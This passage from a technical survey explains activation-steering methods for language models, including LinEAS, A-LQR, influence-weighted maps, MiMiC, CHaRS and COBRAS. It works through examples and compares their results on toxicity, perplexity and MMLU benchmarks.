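1. Move every entry of ω_ℓ − 1 and β_ℓ towards zero by a threshold τ, and set any entry that would cross zero to zero.
2. Multiply each resulting vector v by 1 − τ′/‖v‖₂, or by zero if this factor is negative, where τ′ is a second threshold.
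3. Add 1 back to the scales.

Suppose a layer has shifts of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.05, and both thresholds are 0.1. The first operation gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0. This vector has length 0.447, so the second operation multiplies it by 0.776, which gives about 0.31, −0.16 and 0. If the second threshold were 0.5, it would exceed the vector's length, and the second operation would set all three shifts to 0.

The printed algorithm uses γc₁ and γc_G as thresholds. The usual derivation would also multiply both by the learning rate, and the second by √d_ℓ. Because the learning rate falls almost to zero by the end of training, the algorithm as printed would keep shrinking the edits at full strength when the gradient could no longer restore them. The code presumably scales the thresholds, but a value of γ copied from the preprint may not have the same effect in another implementation.

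The main toxicity comparison used γ = 0, which leaves nearly every unit edited. In a separate test on Qwen-7B, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues raised γ until only about 1% of the units were edited. Toxicity stayed about the same, while perplexity and MMLU improved. Such penalties are known to shrink the parameters they keep as well as the useless ones. Retraining the remaining parameters without the penalty brought no improvement, so the researchers left this step out.

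### Fitting time

The preprint compares how long each method takes to fit with 32 sentences per side.

| Method | Fitting procedure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | linear classifiers | 4 s |
| Linear-AcT | sorting and regression, layer by layer | 16 s |
| LinEAS | 1,000 gradient steps on all maps | 564 s |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | an adapter trained on a classifier's scores | 5,940 s |

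The last method trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and rewards it when a toxicity classifier rates its text as non-toxic. This gives the adapter an unusual advantage, because the same classifier scores the final test. Fitting LinEAS takes about a tenth as long as training the adapter and about 35 times as long as fitting Linear-AcT. LinEAS still takes less than ten minutes, so the extra time over Linear-AcT matters mainly to someone who needs many maps or wants to do the fitting on a phone.

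LinEAS also needs more memory during fitting, because backpropagation has to keep intermediate results that a forward pass can discard. Training for fewer steps can reduce the fitting time. In the guide to their released code, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report that 50 steps with a higher learning rate work well for most edits to an image model. Once fitted, LinEAS and Linear-AcT maps have the same form, so they need the same amount of compute when applied to the same units.

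### Layers as steps in a control problem

Engineers have long studied a similar problem, in which a correction made now affects what happens later. A controller steering a ship, for example, has to allow for how the ship will respond to the rudder over the next minute. Some recent methods treat the layers of a language model as the time steps of such a system, with the activation vector as its state and the steering edit as the control.

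PID-AcT, from *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), borrows the most common controller in industry. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. At each layer, the correction is

K_P × (current error) + K_I × (sum of errors so far) + K_D × (change in error since the previous layer),

where the error is the gap that remains between source and target activations and the three constants set the weights. Ordinary steering uses only the proportional term, which responds to the gap at the current layer. The integral term builds up when earlier corrections repeatedly fall short. This can cause overshooting, and the derivative term dampens it by reacting to how fast the error changes.

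*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) argues that PID-style steering can't respond to what the model does on a new input because it computes its control signals in advance. The paper's method, A-LQR, measures the error while the model runs and uses the model's weights to predict how a correction will affect later layers.

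A-LQR starts with the difference of means at the last token for each layer k. Let μ_k be the length of this vector and v_k the unit vector in its direction. The strength of the feature in an activation vector z_k is the dot product v_k · z_k. The user chooses a multiplier c, which sets the desired strength to s_k = cμ_k. The smallest change to z_k that achieves this strength is (s_k − v_k · z_k)v_k.

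Making that change in full at every layer would ignore how later layers transform it. Skifstad and colleagues therefore approximate each layer by its Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They compute each Jacobian once, at the average activation for prompts with the desired behavior. In several model families, they found that a layer's Jacobians at different activations are strongly correlated, which supports using one for all inputs.

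With linear layers, the problem has a classical solution, the linear quadratic regulator. It minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections over all layers. The calculation works backwards from the last layer and gives a matrix K_k for each layer. The edit is then

u_k = (s_k − v_k · z_k) K_k v_k.

To see how the look-ahead works, suppose the error is a single number, currently 1. The next layer multiplies it by A, and the controller can add a correction u. If errors and corrections count equally, the controller minimizes (A + u)² + u², which gives u = −A/2. When the next layer would double the error (A = 2), the correction is −1 and leaves an error of 1. When it would halve the error (A = 0.5), the correction is −0.25 and leaves an error of 0.25. The controller therefore makes a larger correction when the next layer would amplify the error than when it would reduce it.

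The product K_k v_k doesn't depend on the input, so A-LQR can store it as one vector per layer. Running the method takes little more computation than adding a fixed vector, although computing the Jacobians and matrices beforehand takes much more. The method requires no training, but the user has to tune c and the weights on errors and corrections. Unlike λ = 1 in AcT, c = 1 doesn't correspond to the target mean, because μ_k measures the gap between the two means while v_k · z_k measures strength from zero.

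Skifstad and colleagues group AcT with methods that edit each layer independently, but its sequential version doesn't fit that description. Linear-AcT also responds to the current activation, since its correction (ω − 1)a + β depends on a. LinEAS accounts for later layers too, but only during training. The clearest difference is that a transport map is meant to reproduce the whole spread of target values, whereas A-LQR pushes every activation towards the same feature strength, which would remove all variation in that direction if it fully succeeded.

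### Weighting the examples by influence

Joint training and control methods change how the maps work together but give every example sentence equal weight. Some toxic sentences are much clearer examples than others, and a sentence may matter more at one layer than at another. In October 2026, Dixon and colleagues proposed weighting the sentences separately for each layer before fitting the maps.

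Their weights come from influence functions, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if it trained a little more on a given example. To define a concept, they write short prompts with two possible endings, only one of which expresses it. For giraffes, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" could continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". For each prompt, they take the average log-probability per token of the ending that expresses the concept and subtract that of the other ending. The gradient of this difference shows how the model's parameters would have to change to favor the concept. They scale each gradient to length 1 and average the results into a single direction q.

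An example sentence with training loss L then gets the score

−qᵀ(G + δI)⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Without the matrix in the middle, the score would simply measure whether training on the sentence moves the weights towards the concept. The matrix G measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's predictions on ordinary text, for which Dixon and colleagues use 100 Wikipedia extracts. Its inverse reduces the credit for changes that would disturb those predictions.

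G is far too large to compute exactly for a language model. Dixon and colleagues use an approximation that ignores interactions between weight matrices, which also lets them split each score into one part per layer. They standardize the scores at each layer and turn them into weights with a softmax, so each weight is proportional to exp(score / temperature). At a temperature of 1, three sentences with scores of 1, 0 and −1 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A very high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a very low one puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring sentence.

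The sorted pairing then uses the weights on the target side to add a concept and on the source side to remove one. Dixon and colleagues tried the weights with Linear-AcT and LinEAS. The table gives MMLU scores and the share of text that a language-model judge labeled toxic.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, toxic | Gemma-2-2B, MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B, toxic | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 34.4% | 55.0 | 26.8% | 56.2 |
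| Linear-AcT | 8.3% | 52.4 | 25.7% | 51.7 |
| Linear-AcT, weighted | 3.1% | 43.8 | 17.7% | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0 | 10.1% | 55.4 |
| LinEAS, weighted | 1.8% | 52.0 | 5.2% | 55.4 |

Weighting made LinEAS much more effective in this test without lowering MMLU. The gains were smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where toxicity as measured by the judge fell from 4.1% to 3.4% on Gemma and from 4.7% to 3.9% on Llama. As measured by the RoBERTa classifier, toxicity on Gemma rose slightly, from 0.6% to 0.8%.

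With Linear-AcT, the same weights lowered Llama's MMLU score almost to the level of guessing. When Dixon and colleagues used Linear-AcT to make Gemma write about everyday objects, weighting raised the share of texts containing the concept from 71% to 72%, but it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 91 to 1,010. One possible cause is that strong weighting leaves less data to fit. In a test with 1,000 toxicity examples, the weighted data at the middle layers carried about as much information as 10 to 100 equally weighted sentences. This wouldn't explain why LinEAS worked better with the same weights. Perhaps its joint loss kept errors at one layer from building up at the next, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

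It is also unclear whether the compute-intensive curvature calculation is necessary. Dixon and colleagues compared their scores with a measure that takes less compute, the projection of each sentence's activations onto a difference of means. The two rankings of the sentences had a correlation of only 0.32, so influence functions pick out different examples. But those examples aren't necessarily better, and Dixon and colleagues didn't report how well the maps steer when the weights come from the projections.

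Influence scores were highest in the middle layers, so some layers may not need a map. When Dixon and colleagues left the first and last layers without maps, steering became weaker, but perplexity fell and MMLU scores rose. They suggest that the first layers need to process the text without interference and that edits to the last layers make the choice of tokens erratic, though they haven't tested either explanation.

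## Maps that act on many units together

Per-unit maps look at the distribution of one unit at a time, so they can't see how units vary together. Suppose two units have these activations on four source sentences and four target sentences:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) |
| Target | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) | (−1, −1) |

Each unit takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 in both the source and target sets, so sorted pairing matches every value with itself. Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT therefore both produce the identity map, which leaves the correlation between the units at its source value of 0.8, although the target correlation is −0.8.

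The next layer can easily detect this difference because it computes weighted sums of units. The sum of these two units reaches 6 on source text but never exceeds 2 on target text. A later unit that computes max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 4) would therefore be active only on source text, and the per-unit map would leave that activity unchanged.

### The Gaussian map in several dimensions

For Gaussian distributions over whole activation vectors, the optimal map has a formula much like the one for a single unit. Let m_a and m_b be the mean vectors, and let Σ_a and Σ_b be the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each unit on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. The map is

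T(x) = m_b + A(x − m_a), with

A = Σ_a^(−1/2) (Σ_a^(1/2) Σ_b Σ_a^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_a^(−1/2).

With one unit, A reduces to the ratio of spreads, σ_b/σ_a. In the example, both means are zero, both variances are 5, and the covariance is 4 in the source and −4 in the target. A then has 5/3 on its diagonal and −4/3 off it. It shrinks vectors along (1, 1) to a third of their length and stretches vectors along (1, −1) by a factor of three. It therefore maps (3, 3) to (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, −3), and every source vector maps exactly to the target vector below it in the table.

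Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derived the same map in *Representation Surgery* without assuming Gaussian activations. They looked for the affine map that changes the source activations least, measured by average squared distance. If the map only has to match the target mean, it is a shift by the difference of means. If it also has to match the target covariance, it is the map given by the formula above, which they call MiMiC.

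One test of gender bias used a classifier trained to predict people's professions from a language model's activations on short biographies. Bias was measured as the gap between men and women in the rate of correct predictions. For Llama2-7B, shifting the activations barely reduced the gap, from 0.143 to 0.139, while MiMiC reduced it to 0.085. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

Singh and colleagues also compared the two maps by steering the text of GPT-2 large. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt, took the toxicity score of the most toxic one, and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.39 without steering, 0.33 with the shift and 0.29 with MiMiC. Perplexity also rose, from 24.7 without steering to 28.0 with the shift and 30.7 with MiMiC. Some of MiMiC's advantage may therefore come from a stronger edit, and a larger shift might have reduced toxicity by a similar amount.

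*SAKE* (2025) applies the Gaussian map to knowledge editing, which aims to change a fact the model gives in its answers. It fits the map to the last hidden state of the final token, then replaces that state with its mapped value for prompts about the edited fact.

### Covariance from a few hundred sentences

The covariance matrices are hard to estimate. A layer of Gemma2-2B has 2,304 units, so each matrix has about 2.7 million distinct entries, but 500 sentences provide only 1.15 million numbers to estimate them from. The estimated matrix also has a rank of at most 499, so it has no variance in the other 1,805 directions and Σ_a^(−1/2) doesn't exist. Singh and colleagues have to assume full rank in their derivation.

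Adding a small constant to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible, but the resulting map can stretch activations extremely. This happens when the target sentences vary in a direction where the source sentences barely do, because the map has to expand a tiny spread to a normal one.

Estimates of variance improve slowly with more data. If 1,000 independent units each have a variance of 1, the true variance is 1 in every direction, but the variance estimated from 2,000 samples still ranges from about 0.09 in some directions to 2.9 in others. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by compressing Llama2-7B's activation vectors to 768 dimensions before fitting.

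Full matrices would also take up much more memory, about 1.1 GB for the 52 edited layers of Gemma2-2B, compared with less than 1 MB for Linear-AcT. The shortage of data is also why LinEAS uses a per-unit loss. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), there are far more units than prompts, which would hinder a loss that compares whole vectors.

### Pairing clusters

CHaRS, a method by Abdullaev and colleagues, avoids covariance matrices but still works with whole vectors. It is based on the idea that a concept can take several forms. For example, toxic text includes both threats and obscenity, which may occupy different regions of activation space and need different edits.

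In theory, CHaRS models the source and target as mixtures of Gaussians, pairs their components by optimal transport, and gives each pair its own affine map. Abdullaev and colleagues consider the covariances too noisy to estimate, so they assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, which turns each affine map into a shift. They also tried giving each cluster a separate variance for every unit, but this did not improve the results, possibly because they had too little data.

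The method has five steps:

1. Split the source activations into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster center and then recomputes the centers. Do the same for the target activations. Record the cluster means aᵢ and bⱼ, called centroids, and the share of points in each cluster, pᵢ and qⱼ.
2. Compute the cost of every pairing, Cᵢⱼ = ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖².
3. Find the plan P that minimizes ΣPᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + εΣPᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is the mass sent from source cluster i to target cluster j. The rows of P must add up to the shares pᵢ and the columns to the shares qⱼ.
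4. Give each source cluster the displacement Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ)ΣⱼPᵢⱼbⱼ − aᵢ, which leads from its centroid to the average of its destinations.
5. While the model runs, move each activation x to x + αΣwᵢ(x)Dᵢ, where the weights wᵢ(x) favor the clusters closest to x.

The second term in step 3 is an entropy penalty, which spreads the mass over more pairs as ε grows. It also makes the problem easy to solve with Sinkhorn iterations. These start from the matrix with entries exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), rescale its rows to the required sums, then its columns, and repeat until both sets of sums are correct.

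A one-dimensional example shows the effect of ε. Suppose the source clusters have centroids 0 and 4, the target clusters have centroids 1 and 9, and the first cluster in each set holds three quarters of the points. The four costs are 1, 9, 25 and 81, with a median of 17.

| Plan | Displacement of the cluster at 0 | Displacement of the cluster at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transport (ε near 0) | 1 | 5 |
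| ε = 17 | 1.60 | 3.21 |
| Fully blurred (very large ε) | 3 | −1 |

Exact transport sends the cluster at 0 to 1 and the cluster at 4 to 9. The fully blurred plan sends both clusters to the overall target mean, 3, so the cluster at 4 moves down instead of up.

The weights in step 5 are

wᵢ(x) = pᵢ exp(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/h) / Σₗ pₗ exp(−‖x − aₗ‖²/h),

where h controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. With h = 8, an activation of 1 gives the two clusters weights of 0.89 and 0.11, so under exact transport it moves up by 1.44. An activation of 3 gives them weights of 0.52 and 0.48 and moves up by 2.90. The released code sets h to the median squared distance between the activation and the centroids.

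*IDEEA* (2026) also uses k-means, separately for each attention head, but matches the clusters one to one. This makes the displacements simpler, though a large cluster may have to pair with a small one.

### CHaRS-PCT and the toxicity results

CHaRS-PCT, a variant of CHaRS, restricts how much the displacements can differ. It computes the average v̄ of the vectors vᵢⱼ = bⱼ − aᵢ between all pairs of centroids, weighted by the plan. It then keeps only the first few principal components of these vectors, the directions in which they vary most around v̄. Each activation moves by v̄ plus a combination of these components that depends on the activation's position.

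There are few components to choose from. Subtracting the average leaves

vᵢⱼ − v̄ = (bⱼ − m_b) − (aᵢ − m_a).

The K centered source centroids span at most K − 1 dimensions, and so do the K centered target centroids, so the differences between displacements lie in at most 2K − 2 dimensions. For four clusters that is 6 dimensions, even if the layer has thousands of units. Keeping all the components gives the same map as CHaRS, and keeping none leaves a single vector.

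Abdullaev and colleagues compared both versions with Linear-AcT on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, fitting the maps one layer at a time.

| Model and method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8 |
| CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 0.57% | 3.47% | 15.17 | 50.2 |
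| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6 |
| CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.17% | 4.47% | 9.79 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7 |
| CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4 |
| CHaRS-PCT | 1.07% | 4.37% | 10.51 | 73.3 |

On Gemma, CHaRS and Linear-AcT differ in toxicity by about as much as results vary between runs. The gains are clearer on the two larger models. Abdullaev and colleagues write that neither version of CHaRS harms general ability relative to Linear-AcT, but both have higher Wikipedia perplexity and lower MMLU scores on all three models. Most of these losses are small, but a stronger edit of any kind could produce the same pattern of less toxicity and slightly more damage.

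The comparison also lacks the most obvious baseline, a plain difference of means. That baseline is equivalent to CHaRS with one cluster, so without it we can't tell whether the extra clusters helped.

### The average displacement is the difference of means

Illia Makarov supplied the missing comparison in October 2026 in *One Vector or Many?*, which begins with a short proof. If each displacement counts in proportion to the size of its cluster, their average is always the difference of means:

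Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = ΣᵢΣⱼ Pᵢⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = m_b − m_a.

The first step substitutes the definition of Dᵢ. The second uses the fact that column j of the plan sums to qⱼ. The third holds because the average of the cluster means, weighted by cluster size, is the mean of all the points.

The proof works for any plan with the right row and column sums, however good or bad its pairings are. In the one-dimensional example, the source mean is 1 and the target mean is 3. Three quarters of the first displacement plus a quarter of the second is 2 in every row of the table. (The result doesn't generally hold for one-to-one matching, which ignores cluster sizes.)

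It follows that an activation's push differs from the difference of means by

Σᵢ (wᵢ(x) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

If an activation's weights equal the cluster shares, the push is exactly the difference of means, so neither the clusters nor the plan affects it.

With the default settings of the CHaRS code for toxicity, a token's position hardly affects its cluster weights. Makarov found that the four cluster centroids, which are averages of whole texts, lie close together and far from any one token, so a typical token is about equally far from all of them. Before multiplication by the cluster shares, a token's largest weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times its smallest. The average push differed from the difference of means by less than 3% of its length.

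Makarov then ran the paper's code at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, a small IBM model, and compared CHaRS with Mean-AcT. Eight tests covered toxicity and perplexity for each model at two steering strengths. Before the run, Makarov decided to count the methods as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lay within ±10% for toxicity and ±2% for perplexity. All eight tests met this criterion. The largest measured differences were 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity.

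This is strong evidence that CHaRS at its default settings is ordinary steering in a more complicated form, at least for toxicity in these two models. Makarov did not test Llama3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, so the result doesn't directly refute the gains published for those models. Makarov's runs also chose tokens differently from the published ones, and on Gemma they raised perplexity 3 to 17 times as much, though on different text. Makarov fitted each method only once, so the tests don't measure variation between fits.

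### A sharper map

The proof also suggests how to build a clustered map that differs from a single vector. Makarov built one with the token-level version of CHaRS, which has 32 clusters per side. A small ε sent each source cluster to about two target clusters on average, and a kernel a tenth of the default width let the nearest clusters dominate. This "selective" map edited one middle layer of the model.

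At an additive strength of 3, the selective map left 37 to 39% less toxicity than the difference of means on Gemma, and 51 to 61% less on Granite. The ranges cover three random starting points for k-means. In the main run, clearly toxic continuations fell from 50 to 26 out of 3,000 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite. At a strength of 1, the difference was not significant.

The selective map gave somewhat higher perplexity than the difference of means at the same strength. But the difference of means needed a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite to match the selective map's toxicity. At matched toxicity, the selective map's median perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite, so stronger steering alone does not explain its advantage.

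The measured reduction in toxicity depends on the classifier. Makarov fitted the maps on comments from a public dataset that was also used to train the main toxicity classifier, so the maps may remove exactly what this classifier detects. The advantage on Granite held under two classifiers trained on other data. On Gemma, a classifier for offensive language detected only 9% less at a strength of 3, and one designed for implicit hate speech detected no significant difference. Much of the gain on Gemma may be a reduction in swear words and slurs.

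A nearly constant map also left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on both models. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same plan as the selective map, but a very wide kernel and no weighting by cluster size. Its push is almost the same for every token, though not equal to the difference of means. The selective map was significantly better than this one on Granite but not on Gemma. Because the two maps differ in both kernel width and weighting, the Granite result can't show that treating tokens differently caused the improvement. A better single vector might achieve much of the selective map's effect.

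The plan makes a difference once the kernel is narrow. With ε back at the code's default, the selective map destroyed the text at a strength of 3, and many continuations collapsed into repeated fragments. A possible reason is that scaling up blurred displacements can reverse the order of clusters. In the one-dimensional example, tripling the fully blurred displacements moves the cluster at 0 to 9 and the cluster at 4 to 1. Tripling the exact transport displacements moves them to 3 and 19, which keeps their order.

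A sharp plan can also come from methods other than optimal transport. Makarov did not try sending each toxic cluster to its nearest non-toxic one, or using a random plan with the same cluster sizes. Nor did he test a single vector equal to the selective map's average shift, or a separate difference of means for each cluster. Without these comparisons, it is unclear whether optimal transport works better than a simpler pairing.

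The gains persisted after quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. With both 8-bit and 4-bit weights, the selective map at a strength of 3 removed 88 to 92% of the quantized model's toxicity. It left 29 to 46% less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma, and 56 to 60% less on Granite. A developer may not need to refit the map after compressing the model to 4 bits, because reusing the original map caused no significant increase in toxicity. The 95% intervals for the increase extended to at most 14% of the toxicity that the difference of means leaves.

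### A bridge on the sphere

A transport plan can also connect individual activations instead of clusters. *DiMaS* (2026) uses a fast version of the Sinkhorn iterations to fit such a plan for models that control robots. It can then move an activation any fraction of the way to its mapped value, as AcT does.

In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) add randomness and treat activations as points on a sphere. They use a sphere because they found that the lengths of activation vectors at a given layer vary little between inputs, typically by 2.5 to 7.3% of the average in the four models they studied. Their method, COBRAS, changes only the direction of each activation and then restores its original length.

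COBRAS is based on the theory of the Schrödinger bridge, which comes from a problem the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in the early 1930s. Here, the bridge describes particles that move randomly over the sphere, starting with the distribution of the source activations and ending with that of the target activations. Of all the distributions over paths that meet these two conditions, the bridge is the one closest to ordinary random motion.

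For a finite set of samples, the problem reduces to finding a plan P between source and target activations. All rows of P must have the same sum, and so must all columns. Subject to these constraints, P must be as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to reference weights proportional to exp(−d²/2ε), where d is the angle between two samples. Expanding the divergence gives the same objective as in step 3 of CHaRS, with half the squared angle as the cost, and Sinkhorn iterations solve it too.

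COBRAS moves an activation in small steps, recomputing the direction before each one, rather than sending it to a fixed destination. To get the direction, it averages the directions from the activation towards the target samples and subtracts an average of the directions towards the source samples. Samples count for more if they are close to the activation or if the fitted bridge connects them strongly to samples near it.

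Two factors control the size of the steps. The first is

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos θ)),

where θ is the angle between the activation and the difference of means, and κ is a setting. With κ = 1, an activation that points away from the target behavior (cos θ = −0.5) gets a factor of 0.73, and one that points towards it (cos θ = 0.5) gets 0.27. The second factor is a gate that weakens the edit when the prompt is unlike the fitting data. If the gate starts to close at the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity, a prompt at the 95th percentile gets half the usual push, and a prompt less familiar than every reference prompt gets none.

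Dalili and colleagues compared COBRAS with seven methods on four models. The table shows most of their results for Llama 3.1 8B. Helpfulness is the win rate against the unsteered model, and truthfulness is a combined score for truthful and informative answers. ODESteer follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier in several steps, and SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the difference of means.

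| Method | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 50.0% | 43.0% | 0.218 | 18.6 |
| CAA | 50.9% | 61.0% | 0.152 | 19.6 |
| MiMiC | 54.9% | 52.8% | 0.198 | 18.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 52.5% | 51.0% | 0.199 | 18.5 |
| ODESteer | 56.3% | 62.5% | 0.124 | 19.8 |
| SphericalSteer | 52.3% | 63.5% | 0.123 | 23.0 |
| COBRAS | 59.7% | 68.1% | 0.107 | 20.1 |

COBRAS had the best average helpfulness and truthfulness scores on all four models and the lowest toxicity on three. On Falcon-7B, CAA reduced toxicity further, but its perplexity was five times as high. COBRAS's lead in truthfulness was large only on Llama. On the other three models it was 0.3 to 1.2 points, within the variation between runs.

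MiMiC matches the full covariance, while Linear-AcT treats each unit separately. Even so, their toxicity scores were almost the same on all four models. On truthfulness, MiMiC scored slightly higher than Linear-AcT on Llama and lower on the other three. The two-unit example shows that correlations between units can matter in principle, but modeling them with a full matrix gave no consistent benefit here. Noisy covariance estimates are one possible reason.

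After fitting on truthfulness data, COBRAS also kept scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, close to those of the unsteered models. Much of this was due to the gate. CAA, ODESteer and SphericalSteer also stayed close to the unsteered scores on Llama when Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to them, based on the distance to the nearest source samples. With this gate on every method, COBRAS still had the best truthfulness score, but its lead over SphericalSteer shrank to 1.9 percentage points (63.6% against 61.7%).

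The transport plan's own contribution is less clear. Dalili and colleagues prove that as ε grows, the plan's influence disappears and COBRAS follows the direction in which target samples become denser relative to source samples. This large-ε version would be a natural control, but the ablations in their main text instead remove the gate, the spherical geometry and the factor s, each of which helps.

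COBRAS is slower than a fixed vector because it compares every new activation with the stored samples at each step. In its standard form, it increased text generation time by 32%. Using a quarter of the samples and two steps cut the increase to 7% but lowered truthfulness by 1.8 points.

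## Reducing toxic text

Reducing toxic text is the most common test of transport maps in language models. Later papers largely copy the design of the AcT experiment, so readers can check AcT's results against theirs.

### The AcT experiment

Rodríguez and colleagues compared Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT with ActAdd, AurA and ITI-C on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. In each of five runs, the steered model continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers tried each method on several types of layer and, if its strength is adjustable, at several strengths. For each method, they reported the configuration that produced the fewest toxic continuations while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by less than 1. In the table, output perplexity is Mistral-7B's perplexity on the generated text.

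| Model and method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, judge | Wikipedia perplexity | Output perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.42% | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| ActAdd | 3.96% | 13.43% | 14.69 | 6.67 | 53.0 |
| AurA | 2.12% | 9.04% | 14.18 | 7.04 | 53.0 |
| ITI-C | 0.74% | 5.36% | 14.90 | 7.44 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% | 4.10% | 14.21 | 7.59 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% | 4.14% | 14.79 | 7.99 | 51.3 |
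| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 15.00% | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| ActAdd | 5.57% | 15.73% | 9.71 | 5.85 | 65.5 |
| AurA | 1.90% | 8.12% | 9.52 | 6.05 | 65.5 |
| ITI-C | 1.60% | 6.53% | 9.48 | 6.17 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38% | 5.60% | 9.56 | 6.36 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35% | 6.68% | 9.56 | 6.28 | 64.5 |

Linear-AcT cut toxicity, as measured by the classifier, by a factor of 7.5 on Gemma2-2B and 4.3 on Llama3-8B. It lowered MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively, and raised Wikipedia perplexity by 0.81 and 0.49. Output perplexity on Gemma2-2B rose by 20%, more than with any other method. Some of that rise may be harmless, since a polite continuation of a rude prompt is less predictable than a rude continuation.

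AcT's lead over ITI-C is less certain. On Gemma2-2B, AcT produces about two fewer toxic continuations per thousand, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.6%, chance alone shifts the result of a 1,000-prompt run by about 0.24 points, and Mean-AcT's results varied by 0.44 points between runs. AcT's lead on Gemma2-2B is clearer in the judge's scores, but on Llama3-8B ITI-C scores slightly better than Linear-AcT.

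The methods differ more in how much they depend on the type of layer. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Unlike Llama3-8B, Gemma2-2B also has normalization layers after both. The next table gives the share of continuations that the classifier labeled toxic.

| Edited layers | ITI-C | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|
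| Gemma2-2B, attention | 0.74% | 1.06% | 0.90% |
| Gemma2-2B, normalization | 3.08% | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Gemma2-2B, MLP | 4.50% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Llama3-8B, attention | 1.60% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
| Llama3-8B, MLP | 5.62% | 2.10% | 2.23% |

On MLP layers, ITI-C had no useful effect at any strength that met the perplexity limit. AcT worked on every type of layer, but on the MLP layers of Llama3-8B it reduced toxicity less and lowered MMLU much more than on the best layers. Mean-AcT lowered MMLU by 4.6 points there and Linear-AcT by 3.4, and the judge still labeled more than 10% of the output toxic.

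### LinEAS with 32 sentences per side

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues tested how well steering works with very little data. They fitted each method to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. They then tested four models on RealToxicityPrompts and on the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET) dataset, a harder set of 2,546 prompts. Without steering, the models gave toxic continuations for 3–4% of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and 13–25% in TET. Each cell below gives the percentage for RealToxicityPrompts, then for TET, averaged over four runs.

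| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.00 / 23.09 | 4.00 / 13.39 | 4.30 / 18.62 | 3.92 / 25.16 |
| ITI-C | 1.87 / 18.16 | 1.17 / 7.15 | 2.83 / 15.18 | 2.97 / 20.68 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.50 / 13.88 | 1.60 / 7.76 | 2.23 / 11.08 | 2.25 / 16.04 |
| LinEAS | 1.07 / 12.70 | 0.73 / 4.02 | 2.30 / 12.09 | 1.88 / 15.39 |
| Adapter trained on the test classifier | 1.07 / 7.94 | 0.83 / 3.47 | 1.97 / 5.07 | 1.30 / 6.59 |

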